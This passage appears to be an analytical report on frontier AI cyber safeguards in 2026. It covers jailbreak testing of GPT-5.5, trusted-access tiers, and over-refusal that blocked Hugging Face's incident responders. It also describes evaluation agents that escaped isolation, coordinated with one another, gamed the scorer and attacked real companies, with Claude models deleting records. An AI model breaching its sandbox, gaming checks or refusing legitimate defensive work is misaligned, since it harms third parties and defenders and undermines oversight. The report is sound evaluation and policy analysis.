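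The outside finding clearly led to a change in the safeguards, since Anthropic built the classifier to block what the Amazon researchers had reported. But the change came after release and under government pressure, and if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, it did little to reduce the danger. The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. The new classifier also flags legitimate users' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic later loosened one restriction, so Fable 5.1 allows some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked.

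The dispute also led Anthropic to ask Glasswing partners for advice on safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have helped the company and the government decide whether the finding justified a suspension.

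### Whether the head start was worth it

On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without adequate safeguards. Its case for Glasswing is that defenders who search for flaws now can fix them before that happens. People outside the programme also benefit when they install Microsoft or Apple updates that contain the fixes.

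Still, most defenders had no access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could have given them the kind of competitive advantage that Ahmad and colleagues warned about.

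Power, water and healthcare were among the industries poorly represented in the first group, so in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name them, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. After the suspension, foreign partners had to wait longer than American ones because the government's 26 June approval covered only a set of US organisations.

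Anthropic has since shared some of the benefits more widely without giving everyone the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. In October the company expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, one of which will include the Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the newest model in the series is still available only to vetted organisations.

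Slow patching is a more serious objection, because finding a flaw protects nobody until maintainers patch it and users install the patch. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (about 14%). That figure was early and probably too low, because the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public had not run out, and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report, and the maintainers were already struggling. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

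Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, Claude Security's customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The head start therefore probably helped organisations like Mozilla most, because they could fix what they found. A model that finds more flaws does little good for volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle, unless they also get more people to repair them.

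Rivals also came close sooner than Anthropic's forecast might suggest. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK institute estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded that trend, according to the article. Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5.2 lists its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, at 61.7% on one cybersecurity test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. The scores are not strictly comparable because each company used different tasks. But OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's warning was about companies that might release such a model without safeguards, and defenders have until that happens to finish their repairs.

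## GPT-5.5: UK government testers find a safeguard failure and cannot verify the repair

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, did about as well as Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The institute tested those safeguards before the release. It had started testing OpenAI's safeguards against a different danger almost a year earlier.

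### How the institute and OpenAI worked in 2025

In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI also built special configurations for the next tests, based on the institute's latest findings.

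The institute had the policy text, the monitors' reasoning, and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI could switch off individual protections to let the testers attack one part of the system at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this access, the testers found some failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach.

The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. To fix the faults, OpenAI re-engineered parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further. It also tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so a test of the classifiers alone would have missed them.

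OpenAI says the institute believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The institute was well placed to judge because it had attacked the system both before and after the repairs.

The improvement may not carry over to cyber misuse. Far more people have a legitimate reason to ask for an exploit than for help with a dangerous pathogen, so a cyber safeguard can't block every request that looks alarming.

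### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

The institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company provided one version representative of the model it planned to launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI also supplied the list of malicious requests for the safeguard test.

The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as requests for help deploying malware or stealing passwords. Outside the model, a fast classifier flagged conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second monitor, which classified each response by type of risk and blocked the most dangerous ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended this blocking to large-scale vulnerability research by agents and to the chaining of exploits. Defenders also do this work, but they now needed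 trusted access to use the model for it. OpenAI could also review, restrict or ban accounts that triggered enough alarms.

The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. With it, the model produced prohibited content for every malicious request on OpenAI's list, including in longer sessions where it worked as an agent.

OpenAI had chosen the requests, so it couldn't object that the testers had counted routine defensive questions as failures. Anthropic made that objection two months later to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. But OpenAI doesn't say how many requests were on the list, and the jailbreak was universal only in that it worked on all of them. The result also shows only that the model gave prohibited answers, not whether an attack based on them would have worked.

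It is unclear how long a criminal would have needed, because OpenAI doesn't mention in the card whether the testers could see the monitor's reasoning, as they could in 2025, or whether OpenAI had switched off account bans. Either would have made their task easier than a real attacker's. But once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so six hours of expert work could serve many attackers who couldn't have found it themselves, at least until OpenAI noticed and blocked the method.

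OpenAI's own tests gave little reason to think the model's training could make up for a failure in other safeguards. On difficult cyber conversations taken from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. On artificial examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 97.5% and 97.3%. The tests included legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so the lower score could reflect too much help or too many refusals.

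### A repair the institute could not check

After the institute reported the jailbreak, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards. It doesn't specify in the card which layers it changed. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the problem in the "deployed" version, which would mean that OpenAI had released a misconfigured system to the public. In the card, which is the first-hand account, OpenAI places it in the version "provided" to the institute, so the public version may have been fine. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions a configuration issue but doesn't specify the version.

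OpenAI gives no dates for the test or the repair, but the card describes both in the past tense, so they came before 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and published the card. On 24 April OpenAI added details about safeguards for customers who build on the model through its programming interface, but left its account of the institute's test unchanged. The institute published its own report on 30 April and, according to Digital Watch, said then that it had been unable to verify the final version. The same day, Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out on his blog that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

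OpenAI released the model without waiting for the institute to test a correctly configured copy, and doesn't explain why. Repeating a known attack should take less time than the six hours it took to develop, so even a short delay might have allowed a basic check.

### What would count as a confirmed repair

A reported failure shows that someone got past the safeguards in the version they tested. A developer's announcement of a fix remains a claim until the person who found the failure attacks the configuration that users will get and can no longer get through. The institute could check repairs this way in the 2025 work on biological misuse because it attacked each strengthened version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the repair worked.

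OpenAI doesn't say in the card that the updates stopped the institute's jailbreak. Its claim to have blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak covers only its other external campaigns, but it is easy to read it as covering the institute's jailbreak too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), for instance, presents the other campaigns' result as part of OpenAI's answer to the institute's finding.

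A developer can and should rerun a reported attack itself, but a retest by the finder is also useful. The finder knows which parts of the attack mattered and can change the rest, and a government tester has no product to launch. The finder needs to test the finished product, because a strong classifier doesn't help if some conversations bypass it, as the configuration faults of 2025 had allowed.

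Even a confirmed repair may block only the reported attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers found in its classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability instead of patching the one exploit. A patch and a redesign would both have stopped the original attack, so testers would need time to search for a new one to tell the two apart. Anthropic gave the testers classifier scores and detailed documentation to help with such searches, and was in contact with them daily during critical phases.

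### What the model could do with its safeguards down

The danger of an unrepaired jailbreak depends on what the model can do once jailbroken. The institute tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on its simulated networks. In the results OpenAI published on release day, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the expert tasks on a single attempt, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. It solved 90.5% at least once in five attempts, more than any model the institute had tested before. GPT-5.4 had solved 52.4% on a single attempt and 71.4% in five. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

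The institute's report a week later gave slightly higher figures. According to The Decoder and Digital Watch, the model scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the network. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert tasks, although the institute had earlier reported 73%. Neither outlet explains the changes. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which of the two was better.

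The institute concluded, much as it had for Mythos Preview, that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Again, the simulated networks had no active defenders. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete the industrial simulation. But the institute found that the model kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limits of 50 million per attempt at a short task and 100 million per attempt at a network, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

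Other tests in the card give some idea of how defences might change the result. OpenAI ran 15 simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. In one, the model had to work out a network's detection rules and avoid them, and was temporarily shut out if it triggered too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this test, which the two previous models had failed, although one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only 54% of the time at evading defences. A defended network would therefore probably be harder for GPT-5.5 to attack, but it might still succeed.

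The outside testers also reached different conclusions about GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. Irregular thought the model gave significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers and could help even highly skilled ones. Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, although GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on the centre's standard tests. The two conclusions are compatible because the centre compared GPT-5.5 with a model that was already capable.

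OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, mainly because of tests on real, well-protected software such as browsers. Over several days, the model found credible flaws and parts of exploits, but it never produced a complete exploit on its own. It was poor at deciding which leads to pursue further. Mythos Preview had exploited several flaws in Firefox, though in an easier test. The two models may therefore have differed more in their ability to attack real software than the institute's results suggest.

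That possible difference weakens The Decoder's suggestion that the results meant Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary. OpenAI's release of a similar model also doesn't show that the release was safe, especially since nobody outside the company had confirmed the repair.

### Whether OpenAI should have waited

OpenAI based its case for release on its whole system of protections. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Even if a jailbreak got past the model and the monitor, OpenAI could investigate the account and ban its owner. General release also let defenders use the model for everyday work, while OpenAI kept the riskiest capabilities for verified users. The company argued that this arrangement meant it did not have to decide centrally who may defend themselves.

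Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, replied that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. Government testers could not verify that the model was safe to release, and OpenAI had no obligation to listen to them. He argued that no developer should make this decision alone. He accepted that the updated safeguards might withstand jailbreaks and that monitoring and bans added protection, so he objected more to how the decision was made than to this particular model.

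Hashim is right about the repair, but OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failure and the unsuccessful attempt to verify the repair on the day of release, a week before the institute published its report. Without that disclosure, OpenAI's critics would have had much less information.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the repair could have achieved much. His *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026) argues that if the institute could break through in six hours, equally skilled people would need only modestly more time once the flaws it found were fixed. He still thought that making misuse more annoying would prevent most of it, most of the time. His estimate is a guess, and the biological work of 2025 gives some reason for more optimism, because months of testing and repair made attacks much harder. But the institute had not completed even one retest of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards when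 OpenAI released the model.

When OpenAI previewed the later GPT-5.6 models, it described its practice for reported jailbreaks as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". It had also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. These checks are useful, but OpenAI runs them itself, and it didn't promise in its statement that the person who reported a failure would retest the fix.

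The institute can only retest a model if the developer gives it access, which is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports on 25 September that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but with the cyber classifiers switched off to see what the model itself would attempt.

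## OpenAI's trusted access programme: where to draw the line on security requests

The GPT-5.5 safeguards that the UK testers defeated also stopped defenders from doing some legitimate work unless OpenAI had verified them. OpenAI developed this system of verified access between December 2025 and August 2026, and changed which security requests its models refused several times during that period. It directly attributed only one of those changes to complaints from security researchers.

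### A council and a pilot

In December 2025 OpenAI promised a trusted access programme, though it was still working out which cyber abilities it could offer widely and which it should restrict. It also said that advice from the defenders on its planned Frontier Risk Council would directly inform its evaluations and safeguards, and that it would share more about the council soon. It doesn't appear to have published the members' names or any of their advice since. Its announcements about trusted access in February, April, May and August 2026 don't mention the council, so outsiders can't tell whether the council influenced anything.

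OpenAI then launched the access programme as a pilot on 5 February, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, came out the same day, so defenders' experience with the model can't have prompted the pilot. The company admitted that restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith, but cited no particular complaints. It promised to adapt the programme based on what it learned from early participants.

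To join, individuals had to prove their identity. Willison (2026) wrote that they did this with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. Businesses could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI barred even verified users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

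Users who didn't join could be switched to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Rerouting is gentler than refusal because the user still gets an answer, but it can mislead a defender who gets a clean code review without knowing that the weaker model did it. OpenAI at first notified users of rerouting only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, although API customers could see the model's name in their logs. It promised notices in its other products within days.

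Users, including defenders, could use a feedback command to report that the classifier had rerouted a request by mistake. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements how many reports it received or whether any led to a change.

### Why most flagged requests can be legitimate

Because so few security requests are malicious, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly legitimate ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 1%, or 100, are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones would flag 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. About 84% of the flagged requests would therefore be legitimate.

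The developer could loosen the classifier. Suppose it then wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate requests but catches only 80% of malicious ones. It now interrupts 99 legitimate requests instead of 495, and misses 20 malicious ones instead of 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on what harm the 15 extra malicious requests could lead to and how much the 396 avoided interruptions would have disrupted legitimate work. The looser setting is probably better for requests for help with port scans, but may not be for requests for working exploits against hospital equipment. Offensive researchers can help estimate the harm from missed requests, and working defenders can help estimate the disruption from interruptions.

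The effect on defenders also depends on what OpenAI does after a flag. In February it applied safety checks to accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. Account-level checks most affect people who ask many security questions. At the 5% error rate in the example, a defender who sends 20 legitimate requests has about a 64% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. If a single flag rerouted the whole account, most of these defenders would lose the better model, whereas if OpenAI checked each request separately, they would lose it for one request in 20 on average.

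OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases because Trusted Access might not suit everyone, but it didn't attribute the plan to complaints. By May, its example of a blocked request to the default GPT-5.5 showed a warning on a single chat, which suggests OpenAI had made at least part of the change. It still has to monitor accounts to catch attacks spread over many requests.

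### GPT-5.4-Cyber and the three levels of GPT-5.5

On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also announced higher tiers for users willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. The model could also help with binary reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts need this because they don't have the malware's source code.

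Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants. They included banks, security vendors and SpecterOps, a company that tests its clients' defences. OpenAI wanted them to share what they discovered and help it improve its safety systems. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have received feedback on a permissive model from professionals who simulate attacks, defenders and government testers. But it did not say in either announcement that anyone's feedback had led it to lower the refusal boundary.

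On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The general public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer classifier refusals, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

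OpenAI illustrated the differences with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With default GPT-5.5, either the model declined or the system flagged the chat. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration. The flag came with a suggestion to rephrase the request, or to join the programme if the user did authorised security work. Rephrasing may help a defender whose wording set off a filter, but an attacker would get the same advice.

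The second request was to run the exploit against a live server. The version for verified defenders declined and offered to help check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and tried it on a local test service. The user had given only the server's address, with no evidence of owning it. OpenAI was therefore relying on its checks of the account holder, which confirm the user's identity but not their ownership of the server. The company acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

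OpenAI said conversations with security leaders in government and business had informed its approach, but it didn't link any of the three levels to specific advice. It also asked partners to help show where it needed tighter evaluation, verification or safeguards, so their feedback could have made the rules stricter as well as looser. The preview lasted until June, when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders, according to SQ Magazine.

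### The responders who couldn't use the leading models

The harm caused by over-refusal became clear in July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents were running in one of its own tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its responders had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

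The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. To have a model analyse an attack, responders must submit the attack itself, including the intruder's commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials left the company. It says its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face didn't say how much time it had lost on the blocked requests. The loss may have been small because the company already had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which other victims may lack. One commenter asked what an organisation with few graphics processors should do, and another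 replied that GLM-5.2 could run on fairly modest equipment.

Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was sharing its feedback with the providers. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

OpenAI's Trusted Access already covered malware analysis, and Anthropic had its Cyber Verification Program, when Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the guardrails. Her complaint was too sweeping, but both programmes required approval, and a team in the middle of an intrusion may have no time to apply.

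Fortune (2026) identified the models that had blocked the responders as Anthropic's. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards did so. OpenAI's default safeguards might have caused the same problem, because they blocked a request to demonstrate a flaw that was already public.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of trusted access under the name Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for code review, malware analysis and incident response. Red gives them models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, to research vulnerabilities, test exploits and simulate attacks.

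OpenAI says that Blue removes the system-level guardrails, which sit outside the model and screen security requests. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Daybreak Blue*, describes safeguards "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work". Both descriptions can be right, because the model is still trained to refuse some requests and OpenAI still monitors Blue users' accounts.

Blue seems to address Hugging Face's complaint, though OpenAI didn't give the responders' experience as a reason for creating it. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue fixed the gap the responders had encountered. It could help a team in the same position if OpenAI had approved the team beforehand, but it doesn't affect refusals by Anthropic's models.

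Some responders may also be unwilling to send stolen credentials to any outside provider. OpenAI had warned in April that it might restrict permissive models for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no copy of their requests, making misuse harder to detect. A responder might therefore have to choose between confidentiality and access to a permissive model.

To measure the change in refusals, OpenAI created an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining exploits, getting around login checks and gaining higher privileges on a system.

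| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI linked the improvement from 57.3% to 95.0% to feedback from security researchers. A limited group had used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive model, and reported that it still refused too often, and OpenAI then trained the next model to refuse less. This is the clearest evidence in the programme that defenders' feedback led to a change. However, OpenAI didn't name the researchers or publish their complaints, so outsiders can't check whether the new model answers the requests that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused.

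One customer's account offers some support. SpecterOps, in the programme since April, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort, and that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose this quotation for its launch announcement, so it may not be typical.

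Blue made almost no difference on this test. Even without the outside guardrails, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 98% of the requests because of its training. A penetration tester who wants help attacking a client's live systems will therefore usually need Red. But the test covers only advanced work, and OpenAI didn't publish a similar figure for the malware analysis and incident response that Blue is meant to support. No complaints from researchers about Blue, or reply from OpenAI, seem to have become public since the launch. It is therefore unclear whether Blue has solved the problem for most defenders.

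### What a completion rate can't show about misuse

A model that answered every request would score 100% on OpenAI's test. The company didn't report a separate result for clearly malicious requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber should still decline. The rise to 95% could therefore mean that OpenAI removed mistaken refusals, or that it removed nearly all refusals, including useful ones.

One of OpenAI's published examples shows how hard it is to tell legitimate security requests from malicious ones. The request was for a tool to get past the protections on a Mac's stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's browser cookies. Cookies can keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who steals them may be able to take over the account. A red team might use the same tool to show a client what an intruder could steal. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to. The tool comes close to credential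 theft, which OpenAI had listed in May among the activities it still blocked for verified defenders.

A better test would include malicious requests on the same subjects, as Scale's sets of four do, and report those results separately. Readers would still learn little about how verified users behave, so OpenAI could also publish how many Daybreak accounts it has banned and how long it took to notice the abuse. The 1.5% for general users also doesn't measure how well the public model would withstand a jailbreak.

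The completion rate also doesn't measure whether the answers work. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its reports sometimes being shorter. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the new model outperformed OpenAI's others at every task. A defender who mainly needs thorough reports may be better off with Blue.

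### Checking the people instead of the requests

Since GPT-5.6-Cyber declines so few requests, the safety of Red depends heavily on who has access and how closely OpenAI watches them. OpenAI verifies users' identities, limits them to approved uses, requires legal declarations and monitors what they do. It also has to keep criminals from taking over approved accounts. From June, it required individuals using its most permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing. From September, it required hardware security keys (physical login devices) for all individual Daybreak accounts.

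These checks are weaker when a customer passes the model on to others. In April, OpenAI worried that third-party platforms might give it less information about who was making a request and why. In August it still allowed companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to use the models in security products and services for their own customers, Axios reported. This could help organisations with no security researchers, but OpenAI may have to rely more on the providers to notice abuse.

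Goller argued that model guardrails were never the right way to control an agent, and that a company should be able to see what the agent is doing and limit which systems it can reach. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers similar advice, recommending that they run the models in isolated environments and specify which systems and actions they have authorised. It warns that models with reduced safeguards may cause harm through their own misbehaviour as well as through misuse. An identity check does nothing to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself.

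Google's version of trusted access is the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the program addresses a different problem, that frontier models are expensive and hard to control while smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, some partners get exclusive access to Gemini models for cybersecurity, which they can use in CodeMender, an agent that repairs code. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that Google later went further and offered vetted defenders its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. Like Blue, this is a general-purpose model with guardrails removed, and Anthropic had done much the same for its Glasswing partners. But Google describes Fairwind's members as Google Cloud customers,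 government agencies and security partners, while OpenAI also accepts applications from individuals. A researcher working alone, or a volunteer who maintains open-source software, therefore has a clearer way into Daybreak than into Fairwind.

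## Cyber tests of 2026 that reached real systems

Approved defenders use models with fewer safeguards, and so do developers and outside evaluators, who switch them off to measure a model's full abilities. In 2026 several of these tests went wrong, and the models attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

### Why the test is itself a hazard

In a cyber capability test, testers tell a model to break into something and give it tools and plenty of time, without the protections that a customer's version would have. For example, OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to turn a flaw into a working exploit. It ran the test without its cyber classifiers and without the instructions that tell its coding product, Codex, to stay within bounds. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that Codex's usual instructions and software could cut attacks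 on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate in its research set-up.

Evaluators also repeat these tests many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July, it found that Claude had attacked real organisations in six, about one run in 23,500. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts from those 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

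### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had configured the test environment itself and meant it to be isolated from the internet. But from 8 July some agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside Hugging Face, they used an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name, and took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

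OpenAI let three researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, many of them even though they had reasoned that it was unethical and outside the task.

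The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to pass tasks they couldn't solve. Many of those tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. If Wijk and colleagues are right, taking out any impossible tasks might have removed the main motive, but hiding the answers better would not have.

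OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed cyber testing two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

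Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, after commercial models had refused to help its responders. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found that both companies were dealing with the same stolen credentials. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise that its own test was responsible.

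### Breaches during Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three involved test environments run by Irregular, which had also evaluated GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

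Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. The case dated from January, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found nothing else as serious. It describes the four cases as follows.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
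|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth, but the model attacked after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept reasoning that the environment was simulated |
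| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

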